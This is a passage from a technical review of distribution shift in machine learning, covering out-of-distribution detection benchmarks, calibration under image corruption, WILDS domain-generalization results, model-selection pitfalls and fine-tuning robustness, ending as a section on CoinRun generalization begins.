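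| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.2 |
| FOLD-R | 90.5 / 93.2 | 80.4 / 83.1 | 83.1 / 93.0 | 79.0 / 94.1 |

Most of the improvement is on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, FOLD-R beats MSP by about nine points on far-OOD and three on near-OOD. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, the two methods score about the same. The plain Mahalanobis score does poorly outside CIFAR-10. A refined version also compares each image with a single distribution fitted to all classes, which raises the overall CIFAR-100 average from 65.8 to 82.0.

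Averaged over all four suites, AUROC rises from 84.4 for MSP to 87.9 for FOLD-R, the highest average in the comparison. However, Park and colleagues used a separate set of OOD images to help choose the strength of FOLD's rescaling. When they chose it from ID images alone, FOLD-R's average fell to 86.2, which removes about half of the gain over MSP. A designer who does not know what unfamiliar inputs will look like should expect a result closer to 86.2.

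False positive rates are still high. With ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, the lowest FPR95 that Park and colleagues list for SSB-hard is 73.4%, for FOLD without ReAct. Contamination by images that show an ID object probably explains only part of this. If such images make up 41.6% of the dataset, as in Bitterwolf and colleagues' sample, and the detector accepts 95% of them, it still accepts about 58% of the truly OOD images.

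The best detector also depends on the test. ASH, a 2023 method that removes small feature values and simplifies the rest, has the highest overall average on ImageNet-1K, at 88.7, but scores 77.4 on CIFAR-10, more than ten points below MSP. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) combine detectors to address this problem in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*. The simplest of their four schemes flags an input when at least half of the detectors flag it. They studied 28 detection scores and found that some were complementary and others redundant. They report significant improvements over single detectors, but someone still has to choose which scores to combine, which is easier with examples of the OOD inputs the system will encounter.

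### Calibration under image corruption

A detector only has to rank inputs, but a doctor who reads "90% likely to be benign" relies on the number itself. Expected calibration error measures how far such numbers are from the truth. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

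Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 60 images with an average confidence of 90% and gets 54 right. It labels another 40 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 20 right. Accuracy equals confidence in the first bin and is 20 percentage points lower in the second, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues measured calibration on images with increasing blur, noise and other corruption. As corruption increased, accuracy fell and confidence did not fall enough to match, so calibration generally got worse. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but much less well on heavily corrupted ones. This makes sense because engineers choose the temperature using held-out images from the training source, which contain no information about how the network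 will behave on blurred ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best under corruption in most comparisons.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some recent image models, especially those without convolutions, were better calibrated and more robust to shift than earlier networks. Good calibration on clean images is not enough to predict calibration on corrupted ones, and how much calibration worsens depends on both the architecture and the corruption.

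Better calibration does not necessarily improve detection. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and assigns every image 80% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence cannot separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In Park and colleagues' comparison, temperature scaling raised MSP's average AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 81.6 to 83.4. On CIFAR-10 it barely changed AUROC and slightly worsened FPR95, from 37.2% to 39.3%.

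When an image belongs to a class that was not in the training data, every answer the classifier can give is wrong, so a calibrated confidence would be zero. But the maximum softmax probability of a classifier with K classes cannot fall below 1/K, which is 10% for ten classes. The classifier is therefore overconfident on such an image even if it assigns every class the same probability.

### Why OOD images can have higher likelihoods

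A generative model learns to estimate p(x), the probability density of an image under the training distribution, rather than to choose between labels. A detector can then flag any image with a low density, or likelihood. But several teams have found that such models can assign higher likelihoods to OOD images than to ID ones.

A point can have high density even though the training source almost never produces anything like it, because density measures probability per unit of volume. Suppose each training input consists of 100 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest where all 100 numbers are zero. But the squares of the numbers in a typical input add up to about 100, so the input lies at a distance of about 10 from that point, and its density is lower by a factor of about e⁵⁰. Inputs from an out-of-distribution source that produced only numbers very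 close to zero would therefore have far higher likelihoods than the training data. A flat, low-contrast image may have a higher likelihood than a detailed photograph for a similar reason.

A detector could instead flag atypical inputs, but someone has to choose which property to measure. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that an input of 100 zeros is highly unusual in its distance from the center but ordinary in the average of its values.

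They also argue that p(x) is the wrong quantity even when the model estimates it correctly. The probability that an input came from another source depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. In their simplest example, ID inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the ID data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so −2 and 2 get the same score, although −2 is much more likely to be ID. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, ranks inputs by their value and gets 0.92, the best possible result.

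Li, Lu and colleagues found the same conflict in experiments. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the features of an ImageNet network, then made the fit worse by simplifying the mixture's covariance matrix. As the fit got worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also trained models of different sizes on photographs of faces, and the models that fitted the faces best were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

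The features that a generative model learns also affect detection. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, using its error on each image as the score. The model was trained only on ImageNet, but it often reconstructed noisy pictures from Textures accurately, so its errors were low and detection failed badly. Its ability to reproduce local patterns evidently carries over to images without familiar objects. Detection worked reasonably well on iNaturalist.

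### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li, Lu and colleagues argue more broadly that detectors relying on a classifier trained only on ID data test something other than whether an input comes from a different source. Detectors such as Mahalanobis test whether an input's features are far from the training features, while MSP and energy test how strongly the classifier favors the known labels. An input from a different source can have features close to the training features or receive a confident prediction, and an ID input can have distant features or receive an uncertain prediction.

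A simple demonstration uses a network trained only on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs. When it was tested on dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. In another test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labeled dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

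Li, Lu and colleagues tested how often this happens in larger networks, using two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. For each network and each of three OOD sets, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from labeled examples of the OOD images, which a real detector would have to identify without labels. It still could not fully separate the difficult OOD sets from ImageNet. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses these features. That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries, and a more flexible one might find differences it misses. The test does show that some new objects are hard to distinguish in these features, even with labeled examples.

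Other errors arise because the useful information is present but the detector gives it too little weight. The Mahalanobis score combines all the feature directions, many of which are irrelevant to a particular OOD set. Using the OOD images to choose a smaller set of directions raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set were poor for others. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A designer can therefore tune a detector for a known kind of novelty, but has no general way to choose the right directions for an unknown one.

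Scores that use the logits often mistake ambiguous ID images for OOD images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so uncertainty about the label is reasonable. When Li, Lu and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was about 0.6. The opposite error occurs when a classifier is confident about an OOD image. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

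Two of the examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The logit scores did no better than chance on the "striped" pictures in Textures, but some of those pictures show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. The other example is a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its detectors had FPR95s of 95% or more on SNLI, whose sentence pairs come from image captions, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model could still answer correctly. A detector that accepts these inputs has failed to notice a new source, which may not be a mistake if the model's answers are right.

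The argument shows that these detectors cannot be reliable for every kind of OOD input, but an imperfect signal can still separate many real OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. A detector's usefulness depends on how closely its signal tracks whether an input is OOD, among the inputs the system will receive. Several popular techniques are designed to strengthen that connection.

### Training on outliers

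Outlier exposure adds a collection of OOD images to training and teaches the classifier to be uncertain about them. The training loss becomes

L = E_ID[loss(f(x), y)] + λ · E_out[loss(f(x′), u)]

where x′ is an outlier, u is an even split over the known classes and λ controls the strength of the second term. This gives the network a reason to learn features that distinguish known objects from other things, which ordinary training does not.

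Hein and colleagues used a similar method with noise instead of photographs. They scrambled the pixels of training images or generated random images, blurred the results, and trained the network to give them low confidence. Small changes to the noise could still produce high confidence, so they added a step that searches near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and trains the network on that version. They report that this greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

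Li, Lu and colleagues tested outlier exposure with a CIFAR-10 classifier and an outlier set called TIN-597, following the setup of OpenOOD v1.5. Outlier exposure improved detection of new classes on most test sets, but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as blurred or noisy images. Training the classifier to be uncertain about a wide range of unusual images apparently made it less able to recognize known objects when they looked unusual.

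Another option is to give the classifier an extra class for everything else. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. With an extra class, softmax no longer has to divide all the probability among the known classes, but the network still has to learn the boundaries of "everything else" from a few examples.

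Both techniques can work when designers know roughly what they want to reject. A factory that inspects bottles, for instance, could collect pictures of common foreign objects. The techniques are much harder to apply to a self-driving car, which may meet a different kind of unfamiliar object each time.

### Ensembles and larger models

The networks in an ensemble may agree on familiar inputs, where training constrained them, and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Researchers call uncertainty about which model is right epistemic uncertainty, and distinguish it from uncertainty caused by ambiguity in the image itself. A detector based on disagreement could therefore accept a blurry image for which all the networks give similarly uncertain predictions, and flag an image for which they give different predictions with high confidence.

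Li, Lu and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, even though OOD inputs still exist. They demonstrated this with a linear classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that used features from an existing network. The classifier kept a distribution over plausible weights instead of a single set. With more training images, this distribution narrowed, and OOD detection got worse until it was close to that of a single model.

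The objection is convincing for this small classifier but less so for whole networks. More in-distribution data can determine the weights of a linear layer on fixed features, but it doesn't necessarily determine how a large network behaves on inputs that the training source never produces. Two networks with equal training error can still disagree on those inputs. They can also agree on a wrong answer. If every network in an ensemble learns to separate cats from trucks by fur, all of them may confidently call a dog a cat. Ensembles have been better at keeping confidence realistic on corrupted inputs than at avoiding errors like this one.

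Scale has helped more consistently. A network trained on more varied data is more likely to represent differences that a small set of labels would not require. Li, Lu and colleagues examined 54 pretrained networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detecting OOD inputs with MSP. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP had an FPR95 of 77.4% with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with a very large vision transformer pretrained on images from the internet. Using the largest logit instead of MSP substantially reduced the large model's rate, to 44.8%, but nearly half the OOD images were still accepted as in-distribution. For the same model, the linear oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect.

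Pretraining also makes it less clear what counts as new. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, and networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting them, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy, because they had already seen the supposedly unknown classes. This prior exposure is useful if similar objects will appear in deployment, but the benchmark result overstates how well the network would detect objects that were also absent from pretraining.

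### Detection with CLIP-like models

Models like CLIP, which match images to text, allow a detector to use the names of things outside the known classes. CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers v and each class name, in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", into another list tₖ. It then applies softmax to their similarities:

pₖ = exp(cos(v, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, tⱼ)/τ)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and τ is a small constant. With only the known class names in the sum, this softmax has the same limitation as any other. Suppose the known classes are "horse" and "cow", τ is 0.01, and a picture of a zebra has similarities of 0.24 and 0.20 to those names. Softmax gives "horse" 98%. Adding "zebra" to the list, with a similarity of 0.30, reduces "horse" to about 0.2%, and a detector can flag the image because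 nearly all the probability went to a name outside the known classes.

Li, Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to find these extra names. NegLabel takes many names from word collections and selects those distant from the known classes. EOE generates names of likely lookalikes with requests such as "Give three categories that visually resemble a horse". CLIPN instead learns phrases that express the absence of a class. Some methods, such as LoCoOp, also use images. LoCoOp treats the background regions of in-distribution photographs as outliers and trains the model to keep them away from the known class names.

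Giving the detector extra class names, as NegLabel does, is a better reply to Li, Lu and colleagues than using a larger classifier. The detector no longer depends only on features that separate the known classes, and it can compare "horse" directly with "zebra". Their experiments included networks pretrained with CLIP but tested the usual scores from features and logits, without extra class names, so the results do not show that methods like NegLabel fail in the same way.

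Adding names to the detector's list has limits. A detector with "zebra" on its list may still classify an unlisted animal as a horse, and a completely new disease has no name to add. The model must also have learned in pretraining what the named things look like. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that many papers call inputs with listed names unknown because the detector received no images of them. The method uses broad knowledge from pretraining to recognize things outside a narrow task, so it helps less with things that are new to everyone.

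### Where detection works

Detection works best when OOD inputs differ from the training data in ways that the network's features already capture. In Park and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-1K, ASH has an AUROC of 97.1 and an FPR95 of 14.0% on the plant pictures from iNaturalist. ViM, which combines logits with unusual directions in the features, reaches 98.0 and 10.5% on Textures. These are good results for detectors that don't require retraining the classifier. But on SSB-hard, ViM has an AUROC of 65.5 and accepts 80.4% of the OOD images. Such detectors are therefore reasonable for catching meaningless patterns or pictures from a camera pointed at the wrong thing, but unreliable for catching new species that resemble known ones.

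Unfamiliar inputs are also easier to handle when designers know what kinds to expect, because they can collect outliers, choose relevant features or list the names of likely classes outside the training data. The final test still needs examples that played no part in development.

Failure detection aims to catch a classifier's wrong answers. Uncertainty about the label is the right measure for this task because an ambiguous in-distribution image matters as much as an out-of-distribution one. Consistent with this, maximum softmax probability (MSP) outperformed eight alternatives at failure detection on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD.

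## Which training methods improve accuracy on WILDS

WILDS, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues' collection of ten datasets, tests models under shifts that occur in practice. Models trained the ordinary way, by empirical risk minimization (ERM), are less accurate on every one of these datasets when the domains or groups change. On Camelyon17, where models detect tumor tissue in slide images, accuracy falls from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at a new one. ERM pools all the training examples and ignores which hospital, camera or user each one came from. WILDS records this information, and several other training methods use it to try to learn patterns that hold across domains.

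### Three changes to ordinary training

Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three such methods. In the formulas below, R_d(f) is the average loss of model f on training domain d, and λ sets the strength of a penalty.

CORAL, or correlation alignment, penalizes differences between domains in the network's last-layer features:

average loss + λ · Σ (‖μ_d − μ_e‖² + ‖C_d − C_e‖²)

The sum runs over pairs of domains d and e, μ_d is the mean of the features in domain d, and C_d is their covariance. If one hospital's darker stain shifts the features, the penalty pushes the network towards features that do not depend on the stain. It may also remove useful information, because images from two cameras that photograph different animals should have different average features.

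Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which one final classifier is the best possible in every domain. Suppose the background matches the bird 95% of the time in one domain and 70% in another. The best classifier would rely on the background more in the first domain, so no single classifier that uses it can be optimal in both. A classifier that uses only the bird's shape can be. In practice, IRM minimizes

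Σ_d [R_d(f) + λ · (∂R_d(s·f)/∂s at s = 1)²]

where s multiplies all the logits. If the derivative is not zero, scaling the logits up or down would reduce the loss in domain d, so the classifier is not optimal there.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the loss on the worst domain:

min_f max_d R_d(f)

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.2 on a group that makes up 90% of the data and 0.8 on the rest, while another has a loss of 0.4 on both. ERM selects the first model because its average loss is lower, at 0.26. Group DRO selects the second because its worst loss is half as large.

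### The 2021 comparison

The table gives OOD results from Koh and colleagues. Each dataset has its own measure, and higher is better. iWildCam uses macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones. CivilComments and FMoW use accuracy on the worst group or region, and PovertyMap uses a correlation.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animals, new cameras) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
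| Camelyon17 (tumors, new hospital) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 (cells, new lab batches) | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (new types of molecule) | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat (wheat heads, new fields) | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW (land use in satellite images, later years) | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
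| PovertyMap (wealth, new countries) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon (reviews, new users) | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 (code, new repositories) | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Only CivilComments shows a clear improvement. It tests subpopulation shift between comments that mention different demographic identities, the kind of shift Group DRO was designed for. Even so, Group DRO's 70.0% accuracy on the worst group is far below ERM's average of 92.2% over the whole test set. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains from CORAL and IRM to their implementation, which drew more training examples from the minority domain, rather than to the penalties.

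On the other datasets, the domain-aware methods mostly matched ERM or did worse. CORAL's 1.8-point lead on iWildCam is small, since ERM's score had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across training runs. IRM did especially badly there. Koh and colleagues suspect that the usual estimate of its penalty is biased when domains are small, and some cameras supplied very few images.

The comparison slightly favored ERM because Koh and colleagues generally chose settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods. The only settings they tuned separately were the penalty weights for CORAL and IRM. More tuning might have narrowed some of the gaps.

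The ranking of methods also depended on the test domain. At the Camelyon17 hospital reserved for validation, CORAL and IRM tied for first place with 86.2% accuracy and ERM came last with 84.9%. At the test hospital, ERM came first and CORAL came last, almost 11 points behind.

### WILDS 2.0 and unlabeled data

Labels are often expensive, but hospitals and camera networks collect unlabeled images all the time. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. They left out Py150 because code completion data always comes with labels, and RxRx1 because unlabeled data for its task is not usually available. Depending on the dataset, the new examples come from the training domains, the validation or test domains, or extra domains with no labels.

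They tested three families of methods:

- Domain-invariant training makes features similar in labeled and unlabeled data. Besides CORAL, they used DANN, which trains a second classifier to tell the two sources apart and penalizes features that let it succeed.
- Self-training treats the model's own predictions on unlabeled examples as labels. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update these predictions in every batch. Noisy Student first trains a complete "teacher" model, then trains a "student" on the teacher's predictions.
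- Self-supervision first trains the network on a task that needs no labels, then trains it on the labeled data. For images they used SwAV, which learns to put altered versions of the same picture in the same cluster. For text they hid words and trained the model to fill them in.

The table below gives OOD results on four image datasets. Every method except the first used augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as altered colors).

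| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam | PovertyMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no augmentation | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 | 0.50 |
| ERM | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 0.49 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 | 0.36 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 | 0.33 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 | – |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 0.30 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 | 0.42 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 | 0.45 |

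On Camelyon17, augmentation alone added 11 points, and SwAV then added fewer points using unlabeled slides. The augmentation's random color changes resemble staining differences between hospitals, so they happened to simulate the shift. On FMoW, Noisy Student gained three points over ERM, while SwAV's gain of 1.5 points is about the size of the variation between runs. No method beat ERM on the wheat images or the molecules, and results on the two text datasets were close to ERM's.

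Faulty code probably does not explain these disappointing results. Sagawa and colleagues ran the same implementations on a standard test of the shift from photographs to sketches, and all except CORAL beat ERM. FixMatch did very well there but scored 11 points below ERM on Camelyon17. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating the predicted labels from the start of training may hurt, because early predictions are often wrong. This would also explain why Noisy Student did better, since its labels come from a teacher model that has already been trained.

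The researchers had the true labels for the unlabeled iWildCam images, which came from 3,215 additional cameras. Training ERM with those labels raised macro F1 at the test cameras from 32.2 to 44.0, so the images contained a lot of useful information that none of the methods could extract without labels. A similar experiment on FMoW reached 58.7%, but its added labels came from the test period and regions, so the test was no longer OOD.

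### Results since 2021

According to the WILDS website, version 2.0 did not change the labeled data or metrics, so older results remain directly comparable. Unofficial lists compiled from papers show large gains on some datasets, but they are only a rough guide because they can contain errors and omit later work. The top score in Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* is 46, from a large CLIP model in an entry dated December 2022. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists a self-supervised vision transformer at 95.4% in 2024, and ERM with augmentation designed for the task at 92.1%.

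Recent papers also tend to report much more progress on Camelyon17 than on other datasets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes MBDG, a method that learns how images change from one domain to another and trains the classifier to ignore those changes. MBDG beat the baselines by more than 20 points on Camelyon17 but by only about one on FMoW. This may be because a model can learn to imitate a change of stain more easily than the many ways land use changes over time. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025), a method that brings images of the same class from different domains closer together raised average accuracy on Camelyon17 from 88.7% to 96.7%, but raised F1 on iWildCam only from 31.3 to 32.7.

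The 88.7% in that comparison is ERM's score, more than 18 points above the ERM score from 2021. The two papers evidently did not run the same experiment, so a new method's score in one cannot be compared with a baseline in the other. Setups differ in other recent papers too. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports plain accuracy on iWildCam instead of macro F1. It also describes the FMoW test as withholding whole countries, whereas the official split separates images by year and includes every region in both parts. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses the official iWildCam split and metric but a lighter setup than the official high-resolution one. Comparisons within a single paper are the most informative, provided its author tuned the baseline as carefully as the new method.

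### How model selection creates apparent progress

Training produces many candidate models, with different learning rates, penalty weights and stopping times. In ordinary machine learning, the researcher picks the one that does best on held-out data from the test distribution, but under distribution shift no such data should be available. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the candidates.

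Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared testbed with seven image datasets and nine training methods, and compared three rules for choosing a model. The first chooses the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and chooses the settings that work best on average on the domain left out. The third uses labeled images from the test domain. They call the third rule an oracle and do not consider it valid for benchmarking. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

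| Source of validation data | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST | ERM average | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) |

MMD is another method that aligns features between domains. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule.

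Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose color helps predict the label, but the relation between color and label changes from one domain to another. IRM was no better than ERM when models were selected with validation data from the training domains, but almost 12 points better when they were selected with validation data from the test domain (the oracle). A model that uses color does well on the training domains, so training-domain validation tends to select it, while the oracle can select a model that ignores color. A paper that reported only the oracle result could present IRM as a major advance. Colored MNIST also accounts for IRM's small lead over ERM in the oracle average, since IRM is 1.8 points behind on the other six datasets.

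Weak baselines can also make a new method look better than it is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that the ERM models in DomainBed beat the best published results on all four datasets where they made the comparison. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that some other methods might also improve with the same changes.

On WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that choosing models with a separate set of OOD domains worked at least as well as using held-out data from the training domains. It raised ERM's score on Camelyon17's test hospital from 65.8% to 70.3%, and on iWildCam from 29.8 to 31.0, with little or no change on four other datasets. On DomainBed, held-out images from the training domains had given better results than leaving out one domain at a time. Koh and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because WILDS has many related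 domains, such as different wildlife cameras, while DomainBed has a few very different ones, such as cartoons and photographs. Accuracy on one camera is a reasonable guide to accuracy on another, but accuracy on cartoons may be a poor guide to accuracy on photographs.

The choice of validation data also affects the measured gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. On Camelyon17, the model selected with ID validation data scored 98.7% in-distribution and 65.8% at the test hospital, a gap of 32.9 points. The gap was 22.9 points for the model selected with OOD validation data.

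Choosing models by test score would be especially misleading on Camelyon17, where ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs. If the scores of 20 equally good models were normally distributed with that standard deviation, the best would score about 12 points above their average by luck, which is more than many of the improvements that papers report.

### When OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy

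A method can raise OOD accuracy simply by producing a better model overall. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to modern neural networks, and compared each one's accuracy on ID and OOD test data. On many shifts, the models fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model with 95% ID accuracy should have about 87.5% OOD accuracy, and one with 99% should have about 94.8%. More training data, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but not above it.

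Older theory limits the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy but does not predict a linear relationship between them. Miller and colleagues show how one can arise in a simple case with two classes, each a round cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves their centers in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained without information about that direction, the movement has almost no effect, and the slope of the line is α/γ. The linear relationship can fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, or if someone chooses the direction to harm a particular model.

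R² measures the strength of the relation as the share of the variation in OOD results that the line explains. On FMoW it was 0.984 across 162 models. On iWildCam it was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet but 0.536 for models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues count both iWildCam results as linear trends, but the line leaves almost half the variation unexplained for models trained from scratch.

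Camelyon17 showed no precise trend between ID and OOD accuracy. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance on this task, to 95%. Strong augmentation reduced this spread but did not remove it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relation tighter. One possible cause is that many of the image patches come from the same few slides, so the hundreds of thousands of patches contain far fewer independent examples. Experiments with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images gave this explanation some support.

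On FMoW, an improvement in OOD accuracy may only reflect better ID accuracy, so a method meant to improve robustness should achieve higher OOD accuracy than the linear trend between the two predicts. On Camelyon17, ID accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy, and an engineer choosing among models with 95% ID accuracy could pick one that performs at about chance on data from a new hospital.

### Pretraining and what fine-tuning can undo

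Pretraining on other data sometimes helps a model rise above the line, because the additional data may contain information about the shift. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on FMoW were more accurate than networks trained from scratch on both ID and OOD data, but stayed on the same line. On iWildCam, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's photographs, taken from many angles, teach networks to handle new camera positions. This would matter less for satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

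Larger pretrained models have done considerably better on iWildCam. In Wizwand's list, ordinary fine-tuning of a large vision transformer scores 41.4, about nine points more than the ResNet-50 of WILDS 2.0. FLYP, which has the top score of 46, fine-tunes CLIP with the same image-text matching used in its original training. Most of FLYP's improvement over the ResNet-50 therefore seems to come from the larger pretrained model, and the rest from the fine-tuning method. The larger model would probably score higher on familiar cameras too, so the gap between familiar and new cameras may remain even though 46 is close to the ResNet-50's ID score of 47.0.

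Fine-tuning often raises ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. A network adapted to a few hundred cameras may lose features that were of little use there but would help at a new one. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) looked for this loss directly by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites CLIP's internal representation of an image as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, such as "ladder" or "red paint". After standard fine-tuning, only 19% of the original features remained in use, and the dictionary approximated the new representations less accurately than an output of all zeros would have.

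WiSE-FT, a simple remedy, averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_fine-tuned

With α between 0 and 1, the result keeps some of the original model's breadth and the new skill. In Morelli and colleagues' comparison, this approach preserved 43% of the features. A penalty on any change to the representations preserved 67%, and they report that such general penalties already recover most of the lost robustness. Their own method penalizes features that were inactive in the original model, so fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of existing ones. They report that it matches or exceeds the best earlier methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions. These gains may not carry over to tissue slides or satellite images, for which CLIP probably has fewer useful features to preserve.

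### Undisclosed pretraining data

For a model trained only on the WILDS training set, "out-of-distribution" has a clear meaning, because anyone can check that the test hospital or camera is absent from that set. The term is less clear when pretraining adds other data. Miller and colleagues still called the task's own training distribution "ID", but noted that the additional data changes what the term means. If the developer does not disclose the pretraining data, outsiders cannot check whether it included the test domains.

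MegaDetector, a tool that finds animals in camera-trap photos, usually improves species classification. Koh and colleagues left it out of their baselines partly because its training images are not public, although the trained model is. The WILDS leaderboard accepts entries that use it but marks them separately.

The problem is greater for models trained on huge collections from the internet, because the WILDS datasets all come from public sources. A model trained on public code, for example, may have been trained on the repositories in Py150's test set. Related training data can raise a score even if it doesn't include the exact test examples. Labeled images from 3,215 additional cameras in the same public collection as the test images raised iWildCam's score by almost 12 points. A model pretrained on that collection could show a similar gain without being any more accurate on images from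 a camera network elsewhere.

One response is to avoid pretraining. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains its networks from scratch on Camelyon17 and iWildCam to prevent what it calls "pre-training bias". Training from scratch makes it clear what data the model learned from, but excludes the pretrained models that an engineer would most likely use. Another option is to test a pretrained model on images from a hospital or camera that began collecting data after the model's training ended. Those images could not have been in the pretraining data, although similar ones could.

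## How CoinRun and Procgen measure generalization to new levels

When a program generates a game's levels, researchers know exactly which levels an agent has trained on and can produce as many new ones as they like. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such game, CoinRun, to measure how well agents generalize to new levels. The most common reinforcement learning benchmarks at the time used the same levels for training and testing, so an agent could get a high score by memorizing which moves worked where.

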